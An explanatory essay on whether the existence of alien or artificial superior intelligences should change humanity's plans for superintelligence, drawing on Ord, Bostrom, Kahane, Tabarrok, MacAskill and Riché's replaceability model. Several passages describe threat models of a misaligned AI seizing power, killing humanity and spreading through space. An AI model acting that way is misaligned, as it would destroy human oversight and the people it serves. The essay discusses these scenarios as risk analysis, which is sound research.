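# Whether the existence of more advanced intelligences should change what humanity builds or pursues

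## The question and the ideas it rests on

Minds far more capable than ours may exist elsewhere in the universe, and may soon exist in machines on Earth. Philosophers and others who study the long-run future disagree about whether this should change what humanity builds or pursues. A superior intelligence is a mind or civilisation, whether evolved or artificial, that far exceeds present humans in nearly every kind of thinking. An artificial one is called a superintelligence.

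Suppose that a survey of distant galaxies finds a region three billion light years away where most of the starlight is missing, that no natural process can explain the gap, and that every check confirms the finding. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) says astronomers would look for an egg-shaped patch (the shape comes from the finite speed of light) in which galaxies have an odd spectrum or too few galaxies are visible. Something would be using the energy of whole galaxies, while humanity, on Ord's figures, commands about a ten-thousandth of the power available on a single planet. Which of our plans should change?

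### Four decisions

The plans at issue concern whether to build superintelligence, how fast to build it, what values to give it, and what kind of future to aim for. Learning of the distant civilisation could change someone's view on some of these without changing the others. For example, they might still want superintelligence on the same schedule, but with different values.

Values matter so much here because an early choice of them may last. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the research group Forethought argues that digital agents could hold a civilisation to one set of goals indefinitely by copying themselves exactly, keeping backups and checking their goals against the originals. The grand option for the future is to settle as many galaxies as possible. A modest one might resemble what Forethought calls common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time,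 all wonderfully happy and living on Earth or beyond it as they choose.

### Four cases

How much the discovery matters depends on what the other minds can get to, and on what we can. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so most galaxies are already receding too fast for anything sent from here to catch them. The reachable universe is the part we could still get to. Ord puts its edge at 16.5 billion light years, which takes in about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can see. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the same horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, so that most of the galaxies in deep Hubble images already lie beyond it. And this is the ceiling for travel at the speed of light. Ships limited to a tenth of that speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter. (All of this assumes the standard cosmology. If the expansion stopped accelerating, the limits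 would no longer hold.)

We may be alone. Nobody has found the imagined region or anything like it, and according to *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), decades of scanning the sky have yielded a few puzzling signals that never repeated and no evidence of other civilisations. The Fermi paradox is the tension between that silence and the vast number of places where civilisations could arise. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" during a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950, though *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) points out that others later turned his question into a paradox. The tension grows if spacecraft can reproduce themselves, because a civilisation with such craft could fill the Milky Way in a small fraction of the galaxy's age, and its absence here then needs explaining.

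Other civilisations may exist but be unable to reach the galaxies we could reach. A civilisation that sets out now cannot reach any of them if it starts more than 33 billion light years away, twice the radius of our own reach. One that set out earlier could reach them from further away, and a slow one could start much nearer and still never arrive. Ord thinks that even seeing a civilisation we could never meet would transform us, by inspiring awe, humility and a new ambition to do something on that scale ourselves.

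Another possibility is that others will eventually settle those same galaxies. The physicist S. Jay Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, worked out the geometry for two civilisations that expand at the same speed, neither share nor fight, and keep whatever they reach first. A civilisation that sets out as soon as it sees the other's expansion begin is already far behind. If the other's front moves at 90% of the speed of light, it has covered 90% of the distance by the time light from its start arrives. For a separation of three billion light years, by Olson's formula, the latecomer gets about 35% of the volume it could have filled alone if both sides travel at half the speed of light, and about 6% if they travel at 90%. Below roughly 8% of the speed of light, the two domains never meet. So even if astronomers confirmed the missing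 starlight beyond doubt, we still would not know whether anyone would ever compete with us for a galaxy, because that depends on how fast ships can go.

The remaining case is a superior machine mind on Earth. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading companies that develop them. Distance would not protect us from such a machine, but unlike the makers of a distant signal, it will exist only if people build it. This case can be true alongside any of the others.

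A superior intelligence is not necessarily wise or kind. Olson suggests that even if most alien species did not want to expand, a superintelligence they designed carelessly might do so anyway, because it would tend to grab resources, and that such accidents could be among the largest visible things in the universe.

### Existential risk, alignment and counterfactual value

An existential risk is a risk of the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Existential catastrophe is different from human extinction. For example, Forethought describes a superintelligence that takes power, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans alive much as we keep giant pandas.

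An AI is aligned if it pursues what its makers would want on reflection, and misaligned otherwise. Some writers define alignment more strictly. In Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), it means that the civilisation humanity sends into space serves some ideal moral value and can pursue it strongly, which would take success in governance as well as in engineering. A misaligned AI might also kill everyone and then settle the galaxies itself, so they would not be left empty.

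Counterfactual value is the value an outcome adds compared with what would have happened otherwise. Forethought splits it into two parts. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing special, and K₀ the value we can then expect from the future if we do avoid it. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if we act. The act adds

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The left-hand part is the gain from making survival more likely, and the right-hand part is the gain from making the future better if we survive. In one of the paper's examples, a strong world government would cut the chance of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarianism would make the future permanently 5% worse. If a good future is worth 100, the better odds of survival add 1 and the worse future subtracts 5, so the world government would be a net loss of 4 even though it removes an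 existential risk.

The calculation treats catastrophe as the zero point. How bad a catastrophe would be depends on what would happen to the galaxies afterwards, which other civilisations could affect.

### Choosing alongside a copy

Some of those other minds may reason much as we do, which raises a problem about choice. Joe Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* describes an AI system that wants money only for itself. Somebody makes a perfect copy of it, puts the two far apart and gives both the same inputs. Each must either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Neither can learn the other's choice in time to react.

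Under causal decision theory, you count only what your act causes. You cannot influence your copy, so you hold fixed the probability p that it sends you the million. Sending is then worth p × $1,000,000 to you, and taking is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Under evidential decision theory, you also count what your act is evidence for. Identical programs with identical inputs do the same thing, so you should expect to receive a million if you send and only the thousand if you take, which makes sending far better.

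Philosophers remain split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defends the causal answer for a pair of "psychological twins". Cooperating is a good sign that the twin will cooperate, but it doesn't cause the twin to do so, and a good decision aims at good outcomes rather than at evidence of them. Carlsmith replies that the causal reasoner is weighing outcomes that cannot happen. One copy never sends while the other takes, so there is no point in asking how you would do if your choices differed. His argument seems hard to resist for perfect copies. The choices of merely similar agents are less closely linked, though he thinks a strong correlation should still count. He also grants that evidential decision theory has its own problems.

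If the universe is large enough to contain copies of us, or civilisations in nearly our position, an evidential reasoner treats our choice about AI as evidence about the choices many others make, while a causal reasoner ignores those other choices.

### Astronomical waste

The existence of other minds may undermine an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many potential lives are lost while the energy of stars goes unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Computers built around one star could perform perhaps 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives at once. If each life lasts roughly a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes about 10²⁹ potential lives. For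 readers who are skeptical of simulated people, Bostrom repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans per star, and the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

Bostrom argues that figures like these favour safety over speed, though he acknowledges that they seem to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose at most about 1% of what is at stake, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He concludes that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of over ten million years, and that for a standard utilitarian, reducing that risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Ord's later figures strengthen the case for patience. The reachable universe loses about three galaxies a year, one part in five billion, and would take some 50 million years to shrink by 1%. According to the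 EA Forum's *astronomical waste* entry, many people now use the phrase for the loss from never expanding at all, which is nearly the reverse of the "opportunity cost of delayed technological development" in Bostrom's subtitle.

The priority on safety depends on whose welfare counts. Bostrom says speed also becomes a serious goal if our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and if some people alive today have a real chance of living long enough to benefit from space settlement. Those people would die of old age if the technology came late. A total utilitarian, in his view, should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

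Both versions of the argument assume that the unused stars are ours to use or to waste. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that this might be wrong. He counts only the Virgo Supercluster because, in a larger region, we can be less sure that no other civilisation will have colonised parts of it before we arrive. The footnote covers civilisations that get there first, but not those that would come later and only if we failed. Extinction is as much worse than delay as he claims only if the stars stay unused after we die out.

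A rival civilisation only slightly weakens the case for ranking safety above speed. In the example above, with both sides moving at 90% of the speed of light, Olson's geometry implies that the latecomer would lose about 0.3% of what it could still win by delaying a million years, compared with 0.02% if it had no rival. The loss is about fifteen times larger, but still smaller than that from one percentage point of extinction risk, unless the rival's front is already much closer. A rival has a larger effect on the value of our survival. If another civilisation would settle the same galaxies after our extinction, our survival adds only the difference between what we would do with those galaxies and what they would do. Riché considers the possibility that this difference is small, and acknowledges that it "somewhat contradicts" Bostrom's argument.

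## The view that other minds change our importance but not our worth

Other civilisations might reduce what our survival adds if they could settle the same galaxies as us, and might still change how important we are if they are too far away to do so. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane argues that human lives have the same value in themselves whether or not anyone else exists, but that they deserve far more attention if nobody does.

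### Value and importance

People often feel that nothing human can matter in a universe so large. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought this was a confusion, because there is no cosmic point of view and so no cosmic test for us to fail. Kahane thinks Williams answered a different question, which is whether anything is valuable independently of what humans care about. If science rules out objective value, it does so whatever the universe's size. And someone who believes that all value comes from human attitudes can still compare the value of things across the whole universe, just as someone who thinks mathematics is a human invention can still calculate the universe's age.

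Kahane's own argument begins with intrinsic value, the value something has because of what it is like in itself. Pain is bad because of how it feels, so the same pain is just as bad in a tiny universe as in an infinite one, and at the edge as at the centre.

Something is important, or significant, as Kahane also puts it, if it has or brings about enough value to make a difference. Important things deserve attention and concern, but how much they deserve, unlike their worth, depends on what else of value is in view. If you have just witnessed a terrible tragedy, you shouldn't obsess over a stain on your suit, though the stain is as big as it would be on any other day. An accident that fills pages of the Didcot Gazette may get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in a history of England. Cosmic importance is the attention something deserves when you consider everything of value,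 everywhere.

England is more important than Didcot because more happens there that matters, not because it is larger. In the same way, the size of the universe does not by itself make us unimportant. Kahane compares a person in agony among rows of fellow sufferers, whose pain is lost among theirs, with a person in agony alone. The lone sufferer's pain is just as important in a vast empty hall as in a closet. As far as anyone can tell, the universe is almost entirely empty, like the hall, and our importance depends on whether it contains other minds.

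In *Are we cosmically insignificant?* (2013), the philosopher John Danaher expressed the importance of an event as a fraction, its value divided by the value of everything in the universe. If the universe contains one child being tortured and nothing else of moral concern, that torture has an importance of 1. If ten thousand children are being tortured, each child's torture has an importance of 1/10,000, although each suffers as much as the lone child.

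The fraction is only a rough guide, because value can be negative. In a universe whose joys and sufferings cancelled out, the denominator would be zero. In *Importance, Fame, And Death*, Kahane faces a similar problem with Napoleon, who was obviously important even if the good and the harm he did roughly balance. Kahane suggests counting the good and the bad separately, but isn't sure that this solves the problem.

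### If we are alone

Kahane later set out the argument in numbered steps, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* (2021). Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. How important something is within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the overall intrinsic value there, compared with other things in the domain.
2. So its cosmic importance depends on how much difference it makes to the value of the entire universe, compared with other things.
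3. If only one thing in the universe has intrinsic value, the value of the universe just is the value of that thing, which therefore makes the greatest difference possible.
4. Life on Earth has intrinsic value.
5. So if nothing outside the Earth has intrinsic value, life on Earth is cosmically important.

Kahane's conclusion depends on our being the only intelligent life in the universe, and he does not claim to know whether we are. If we are, our extinction might end all value in the universe, and making a hell on Earth would make the universe bad. Our importance would not be to our credit, since we would be the best only by being better than cosmic dust and "narrowly edging the apes".

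Almost everyone accepts the fourth step, including pessimists, who think the value of life on Earth is negative. The claim that a lifeless universe would be worthless is easier to doubt. If the Grand Canyon has value even when nobody sees it, then so do trillions of canyons on other planets, which together might outweigh us. Kahane finds it absurd to look at the night sky and feel insignificant because it contains so many canyons. A god choosing between a universe of magnificent chasms that no one sees and a dull one with sentient life should clearly create the second. The philosopher Iskra Fileva makes a stronger claim in a 2023 essay for the University of Colorado Boulder. She argues that conscious life is the source of all mattering, so it is hard to see how a planet full of it could matter less than we thought.

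Kahane adds that being alone might make us more valuable as well as more important. The remains of a shattered antique statue are worth more if few similar statues exist, and most if there are no others. He calls this extrinsic value, because it depends on something outside the statue. By the same reasoning, we are more precious if the universe is larger and emptier.

The idea that rarity adds to our worth fits badly with the rest of the view, because it implies that news of other civilisations would lower our worth and not just our importance. In the 2021 paper, Kahane agrees with a critic that a thing's value does not depend on what else of value exists, and his argument there does not rely on rarity. The argument is also more convincing without it. Being the only one of its kind could plausibly make a statue more valuable, and perhaps a whole culture, but a pain would not hurt more if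 it were the only one in the universe.

### If we have company

Kahane assumes that if other civilisations exist, very many do, and that we would then lose most of our importance. In a 2016 blog post, *Anybody Out There?*, he writes that our extinction would still be awful, but on the scale of the universe "no more than a sad footnote". He compares it to the loss of an early copy of *Hamlet* in an England with several other playwrights as great as Shakespeare. The loss would matter less, though the play would be just as wonderful. We would keep some importance, since we would still make our small contribution to the total.

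Kahane thinks it would be even worse if many of the others were more advanced than us and our greatest achievements were minor compared with theirs. By Danaher's fraction, one civilisation with a million times our value would reduce our importance as much as a million civilisations like ours.

Kahane needs some premise that greater intelligence brings greater value in order to place humans above other animals. Without one, his argument would show only that life on Earth is important, including toads, which he says would be astonishing if there were nothing like them anywhere else. He says almost everyone agrees that human intelligence, with the achievements and failures it makes possible, brings a distinctive and superior kind of value. But if value increases with intelligence from toads to humans, it is hard to see why it should stop increasing there, so a superior intelligence might have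 more value than we do.

Kahane seems to accept that other beings could have more value than we do. If God exists, he writes, our value is "absurdly negligible" next to God's perfect goodness, and we probably rank below the angels too. He also says that beings "as good, or much better" than us could have evolved in our place. But he never says that value rises steadily with intelligence, and he ranks God so far above us because of God's goodness, not God's intelligence.

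Whether he has to accept it for every superior intelligence depends on why intelligence matters, which he leaves open. Some people think it matters because it increases the capacity for well-being. On that account, an alien that felt more than we do would outrank us, but a superintelligent machine that felt nothing would not. If intelligence matters because of what it achieves, the machine might outrank us too. Others, following Kant, give immense value to rational agency itself. They could say that this value belongs equally to anyone who can reason and act on reasons, which would keep us above toads without putting us below anyone. This seems the best way to block the inference, but it is suspiciously convenient to put the last threshold just below us, and a superior intelligence might know of another that we haven't reached.

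Being less important would not by itself make it acceptable to harm us. Kahane separates importance from moral status. Confucius and Nelson Mandela were far more important than most people, but they were not entitled to more weight in decisions about how to treat people. This distinction is less reassuring if superior intelligences differ from us as we differ from toads, rather than as Mandela differed from his neighbours.

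### Whether importance requires power

Some philosophers reject this approach because it makes our importance depend on whether other minds exist. In *Do we matter in the cosmos?* (2017), the philosopher Nick Hughes points out that Pascal and the other writers who lamented our insignificance wrote about how small and brief we are, and never mentioned other civilisations. Hughes feels just as insignificant when he imagines a barren universe as when he imagines one full of life, and perhaps more so. He thinks the feeling is about power. A mass of warm, moist air can be significant in the formation of a hurricane, even if the storm hurts nobody, because it is one of the main causes. We have no such influence on almost all of space. He suspects we would feel "rather pleased with ourselves" if we could steer stars and bend the course of the universe to our purposes.

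Kahane replies with an imaginary device that changes the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. It would give us enormous causal reach, but we would have no reason to move the planets one way rather than another. He thinks that after a moment of pride, we would feel no more important than before. Hughes's example is appealing because steering the universe to suit our purposes would presumably let us do something worthwhile.

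Kahane finds a possible compromise in the work of the philosopher David Benatar, which is that to be cosmically important, you must make a difference to value by having effects across the cosmos. Nothing we do has much effect beyond the Earth, so on this view we are unimportant even if we are alone. Kahane objects that the area we affect matters only if it contains something of value. The mayor of New York City, for example, is more important than the governor of Alaska, even though Alaska is much larger.

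He also argues that a part can change the value of a whole without causally affecting the rest of it. If a modestly pleasant life ends in a period of terrible suffering, the whole life is much worse, though the suffering had no effect on the earlier years. And if Max Brod had burned Kafka's manuscripts, as Kafka asked him to, Kafka would still have written landmarks of European literature, but nobody would ever have read them. In the same way, what happens on Earth could settle whether the universe is good or bad overall without having any effect on distant stars.

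Kahane better explains what deserves attention, while Hughes may well be right about why people feel small. Power does become relevant if other intelligent beings exist. Kahane concedes that far-reaching influence on them may then be the only way for us to be cosmically important.

### Whether meaning is at stake

Thomas Nagel's 1971 article "The Absurd" gives a reason not to worry about scale. If our lives are absurd at our present size, he asked, why would they be any less absurd if we filled the universe? He also argued that if what we do today won't matter in a million years, then what happens in a million years doesn't matter today, including the fact that our actions will no longer matter.

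Danaher examined these arguments in *Revisiting Nagel on the Absurdity of Life (Part One)* (2013), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, and found them weaker than they look. He argues that the future can matter now because people change how they live based on what they expect to happen. He agrees with Nagel about size, and imagines a person who almost fills a small, otherwise empty universe and can only sit there until it collapses. That life seems more absurd than ours. But he suspects that people who call us specks of dust are worried about how little they can influence, a view close to what Hughes later said.

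Nagel's arguments are about space and time and do not mention other civilisations, but one could extend them. If my friendships are meaningful on a planet with billions of other people, it is hard to see how a billion more inhabited planets could make them less meaningful. After reading Kahane a couple of months later, Danaher still held that the size of the universe takes nothing away from us, but he granted that a universe full of intelligent life would make us less significant, though he did not know by how much.

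The disagreement here is smaller than it seems, because a life can have either meaning or importance without the other. Kahane himself says that many meaningful lives are not important, and that the leader of a sprawling intergalactic civilisation could still wonder whether life had any meaning. He can therefore accept that other minds would not change the meaning of our lives.

### Reasons to act differently

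Kahane's remarks on what we should do are in tension. He says in the blog post that whether we are alone "won't directly change how we ought to live", but he writes in the 2013 paper that if we are alone, our efforts to avoid disaster gain "a cosmic urgency", on top of the reasons we already have. If being alone would give us an extra reason to survive, learning that we are not alone would take that reason away.

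The best argument that company changes nothing is arithmetical. Suppose that a good human future is worth 100, and that some precaution lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The precaution adds 1. Now suppose there are also a million distant civilisations, each worth 100, that we can never affect and that will never come here. Our share of the total falls to about one part in a million, but the precaution still adds 1. Its counterfactual value is exactly what it was. (This assumes that the value of separate lives simply adds up, which some theories deny.)

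We can't choose which civilisation to help, so we lack the reason that an impartial observer with that choice might have to attend to others first. Similarly, a nurse who learns of full hospitals on another continent has no reason to neglect the patients on her own ward, because the attention she took from them wouldn't reach anyone else. Kahane also holds that each of us is already insignificant among billions of people, and nobody concludes that we should take less care of our children. As Hughes puts it, most of what matters to us "is right here on Earth".

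We also should not try to maximise our importance. A civilisation could increase its share of the universe's value by wiping out its neighbours, which would make it more important and the universe worse. Kahane argues that importance can be good for a person if it reflects what they have done and comes from a positive impact, but he warns that the desire for it can turn vicious when more impartial aims do not govern it. By contrast, the philosopher Joshua Glasgow argues in *The Significance Impulse*, according to Sonoma State University's summary, that being especially significant would improve neither our well-being nor the meaning we take from life. Even if Kahane is right and the existence of other minds would deprive us of something good, we might have reason to regret the loss without there being anything to do about it. Lougheed defends this kind of regret in *Benatar and Metz on Cosmic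 Meaning and Anti-natalism*, arguing that it is fitting to be sad about death even though nobody can escape it.

The case for acting differently has to appeal to something other than the sum of value, such as the view that the universe should contain some intelligent life rather than none. If we are alone, a single disaster could end intelligent life for good, whereas in a populated universe it would go on without us. Someone who holds this view therefore has more reason to be cautious if we are alone, for example by building superintelligence more slowly. Since nobody knows whether we are alone, they should give this extra reason weight in proportion to the chance that we are.

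Another candidate is originality. *How Human Life Matters in the Universe* (2019), a reply to Benatar, suggests that human life would gain meaning from the cosmic perspective if we achieved something fundamental, such as working out how life began. In a crowded universe, thousands of civilisations may have done that long ago. Kahane thinks that even a minor contribution to philosophy means more if humanity isn't "merely treading well-worn paths". Understanding how life began would still be good for the people who understood it. But anyone who wants humanity to pursue grand projects mainly to add something new to the universe would have less reason to pursue them, and perhaps more reason to choose projects for the sake of those taking part.

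When it comes to survival, these considerations seem weaker than the arithmetic. Most reasons to avoid extinction concern the people who would die and the good lives that would never happen, and the existence of distant minds changes neither. The considerations matter more to the choice between a grand future and a modest one, because people often want grand things partly to be the first or the greatest.

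It may also be a mistake to count every civilisation when judging our importance. A commenter under Kahane's post asked whether beings we can never affect, and who can never affect us, make any difference to it. Kahane's definition leaves room for this doubt because it makes importance relative to a domain. For a decision, the natural domain is the part of the universe that the decision could affect. If nobody else is in that part or will ever reach it, we are as important there as we would be in an otherwise empty universe, however many civilisations exist elsewhere.

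## The view that others would replace us

The argument that distant civilisations leave the value of our survival unchanged assumes that they will never come here. If they would settle the galaxies we left empty, we would be at least partly replaceable. We are replaceable to the degree that others would produce the value we would have produced. The more replaceable we are, the less our survival adds to the long-run future.

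### Parfit's comparison, with aliens

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. With a population of eight billion, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people. The larger war would kill only 80 million more, but it would also prevent the births of everyone who would have lived later if the survivors had rebuilt, and over billions of years that could be a far larger number.

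In *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* (2022), the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok adds aliens to the comparison. He imagines an astronomer who discovers that the night side of a planet around Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is lit up. A civilisation that close would suggest that the galaxy holds billions of them. Suppose also that future welfare counts as much as present welfare and that, as the philosopher Peter Singer argues, a being's welfare counts whatever its species. Then if we all died, someone else would fill the galaxy, and their lives would matter as much as ours. The larger war would be worse than the smaller one by little more than 80 million deaths, so avoiding the smaller war would matter far more, relative to avoiding the larger one, than Parfit thought.

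Tabarrok thinks that finding even single-celled life on a nearby planet would have a similar effect, because it would raise our estimate of how often intelligence arises. He adds that another primate or the octopus might take our place on Earth, and that a ten-million-year wait would hardly matter on the scale of the whole future.

Tabarrok concludes that we should take more risks. He argues against Bostrom's Maxipok, which Forethought states as the rule that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Suppose a cautious policy is certain to lead to a future worth 40, while a bold one has a 60% chance of a future worth 60 and a 40% chance of extinction. If nobody would replace us, the bold policy has an expected value of 36, so the cautious one is better. But if aliens would make a future worth 30 out of what we left behind, the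 expected value of the bold policy rises to 36 + 12 = 48, and we should choose it instead. Tabarrok therefore thinks that AI and biotechnology, which might destroy us or bring something close to utopia, would look better after the discovery of such aliens, and that climate change, which is unlikely to kill everyone, would look worse by comparison.

AI is a poor example of such a gamble. The bold policy is better only if the catastrophe leaves the galaxies free for someone else, as a pandemic would. A commenter under Tabarrok's post objected that a misaligned superintelligence would spread beyond Earth and threaten the aliens too.

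Replacements may also take a long time to arrive. In *What Is At Stake?*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that our descendants will have about a billion years, give or take a factor of ten, before they meet aliens. If we died out, all the lives they would have lived in that time would be lost. That loss alone would probably prove Parfit right, unless the aliens were as close as Proxima Centauri and could replace us quickly. Hanson thinks our influence on the mix of cultures after contact is also at stake, so he wants humanity not just to survive but to become "worthy of emulating".

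The argument also depends on how much value the replacements would create from the same resources. *Alien Counterfactuals* (2022), a reply posted the same week, notes that Tabarrok assumes aliens would turn resources into value as efficiently as we would. It accepts this as a starting point because nobody has good evidence to the contrary, but suggests that models of how civilisations form might one day show whether ours is unusual.

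### MacAskill and Ord

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord (2023) proposed plotting the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The value of our future is the area under the curve, and the value of changing our path is the area between the old curve and the new one.

The philosopher William MacAskill replied that his own worry was about the value that others would create without us, which the curve leaves out. He thought it reasonable to believe that if we died out, there would be a 90% chance of another technological species evolving on Earth, a 90% chance of aliens settling the star systems we would have settled, and similar value in what they built. If those chances are independent, there is only a 1% chance that nobody replaces us, and the long-run loss from extinction is about 1% of what people usually assume. They are probably not independent, though, since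 both depend on how easily intelligence evolves. If aliens will settle the galaxy anyway, MacAskill wrote, preventing our extinction is about "how interstellar resources are used, not whether they are used at all".

Ord agreed that aliens could change the analysis. He had left them out because he thinks we are more likely than not to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect, and because civilisations might interact in many ways and it isn't obvious how best to model them. He still considered the existence of aliens there quite plausible and worth analysing. His doubt draws on work he did with two Oxford colleagues in 2018. According to the SETI Institute, that work found at least a 40% chance that we are alone in the visible universe. The chance that we are alone in the reachable universe is higher, because it is much smaller.

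In the same discussion, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, Ord explained that his curves do not subtract what would have happened otherwise. He prefers to draw one curve for each option and compare them. He also considered plotting humanity's effects on the value of all beings, but noted that such a curve has the drawback that it might not stay at zero after our extinction. But if others could replace us, a curve that drops to zero when we go extinct overstates the loss, so the comparison would have to include the replacements somewhere.

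Being probably alone makes us harder to replace, but the chance that others exist still lowers the value of our survival. If there is an even chance that we are alone, and any aliens would replace us completely, our survival keeps half its long-run value. That would hardly affect the choice between safety and speed. In Bostrom's calculation, one percentage point of extinction risk outweighs a delay of ten million years, and halving the value of survival would reduce that to five million.

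MacAskill thought that competition might increase what we lose by delaying. He considered grabby civilisations, which expand fast, visibly change what they hold and stop others arising there. He calculated that if we will meet them in a billion years, each year of delay loses us a millionth of the resources we could have had, so a pause of a thousand years would lose us 0.1%. This estimate seems several hundred times too high, because a civilisation that has a billion years to expand and starts one year late loses about a billionth of the radius it could have reached, and so about three billionths of the volume. MacAskill did not think that even a 0.1% loss was enough to change what we should do.

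### Three hypotheses

In 2025, Riché turned the argument into a model of space-faring civilisations, biological or machine, that settle other star systems and use their resources. He states three hypotheses about them.

The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that we should make decisions on the assumption that space-faring civilisations will eventually take most of the resources ours would have taken, even if ours never exists. Riché's best guess is that others would recover 84% of those resources, and a more conservative estimate is 64%. Both figures assume evidential decision theory, at least enough to count the choices of our exact copies. He thinks the hypothesis is mostly false under causal decision theory.

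The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that other space-faring civilisations would produce about as much value per unit of resources as ours would. Riché speculatively guesses that they would produce 95% to 99% as much, largely because we know too little to predict how a civilisation's ancestry affects its distant future. He uses 90% in his calculations to be conservative.

The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis combines the two. If others would take most of what we leave and use it about as well, then whether humanity becomes space-faring matters little compared with how good its civilisation would be if it did. Riché measures how close this is to the truth by dividing the value of the future if humanity does not become space-faring by its value if humanity does. A ratio of 0 means that nobody would replace us, and a ratio of 1 means that our replacements would do just as well. His figures give 0.84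 × 0.90, or about 0.75.

### The formula

Let S be the event that humanity becomes space-faring, which includes the case in which an AI kills everyone and then spreads through space. Let A be the event that humanity's AI is aligned, so P(A|S) is the chance that what spreads from Earth is aligned. Let C be the value that others would produce if nothing spread from Earth.

Riché gives an aligned space-faring civilisation a value of 1 and a misaligned one a value of 0. The expected value of the future, U, is then the sum over three outcomes:

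U = S × P(A|S) × 1 + S × (1 − P(A|S)) × 0 + (1 − S) × C

The middle term vanishes, which leaves

U = S·P(A|S) + (1 − S)·C.

Aliens have to align their own AI, and Riché assumes they succeed as often as we do. He therefore sets C equal to the ratio times P(A|S).

In his optimistic case, we have an even chance of aligning our AI. An aligned AI always leads to a space-faring civilisation. A misaligned one does so half the time, and otherwise ends our prospects without spreading. That could happen because destroying humanity is easier than destroying humanity and surviving. Intellectual work might be enough to kill everyone, while an AI that wanted to keep going afterwards would also need machines that could do physical work. So

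S = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and

P(A|S) = 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67.

If the ratio is 0, then C is 0 and U is 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.5. If the ratio is 0.75, then C is 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.5, and U is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. The future looks better with replacements available because the quarter of cases in which nothing spreads from Earth still have value.

Decisions should depend on how much U rises when we improve one of the probabilities. Suppose better defences against pandemics make humanity more likely to become space-faring, without changing P(A|S). Each unit of probability they add replaces an outcome worth C with one worth P(A|S) on average, for a gain of P(A|S) − C. That gain is 0.67 if the ratio is 0, meaning we are irreplaceable, and 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17 if the ratio is 0.75. Keeping a misaligned AI from spreading replaces an outcome worth 0 with one worth C, so the gain is 0 if the ratio is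 0 and 0.5 if it is 0.75. Making what spreads more likely to be aligned, with S unchanged, replaces an outcome worth 0 with one worth 1, so the gain is 1 at either ratio.

These gains match Riché's results. He also gives a version that adjusts for how hard each probability is to change. Moving a probability from 50% to 51% is usually easier than moving it from 98% to 99%, so he multiplies each gain by p × (1 − p), where p is the probability the work is meant to change. For pandemic defences with a ratio of 0, for example, that is 0.67 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.12. The table shows his figures for the optimistic case.

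| Purpose of the work | Gain, ratio 0 | Gain, ratio 0.75 | Weighted gain, ratio 0 | Weighted gain, ratio 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make humanity more likely to become space-faring | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Keep a misaligned AI from spreading | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Make what spreads more likely to be aligned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Split effort equally between survival and alignment | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

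The weighted figures seem to overstate the value of work on AI somewhat. Keeping a misaligned AI from spreading helps only if the AI is misaligned, which it is half the time in this case, so 0.12 should be about 0.06. Improving the odds that what spreads is aligned helps only if something spreads, which lowers 0.22 to about 0.17. The ranking stays the same.

### Extinction, alignment and containment

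With a ratio of 0.75, preventing extinction loses three quarters of its long-run value. In this model, extinction means nothing from Earth ever spreads, so the discount applies to preventing pandemics and nuclear war, but not to preventing an AI from killing us and settling the galaxies. Extinction in this sense may be fairly unlikely. At the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, which Toby Tremlett (2025) organised on the Effective Altruism Forum in March, MacAskill put the chance of our passing a point of no return this century at roughly 1% to 5%. Fin Moorhouse put the chance of this kind of extinction at much less than 1%, because he struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind.

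The discount would give people who fund biosecurity mainly for the sake of the distant future a reason to move some of that money. Riché estimates that the largest funder in the effective altruism movement, then called Open Philanthropy, spent 4.0% of its 2024 grant money on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% on risks from advanced AI.

On this view, the main target becomes raising the chance that AI is aligned if humanity survives. Riché thinks that people working on AI safety currently try to raise the chance that humanity both becomes space-faring and has aligned AI. They could do this partly by improving the odds of survival, without making a surviving civilisation any more likely to be good. That part of the work is worth much less if others would replace us.

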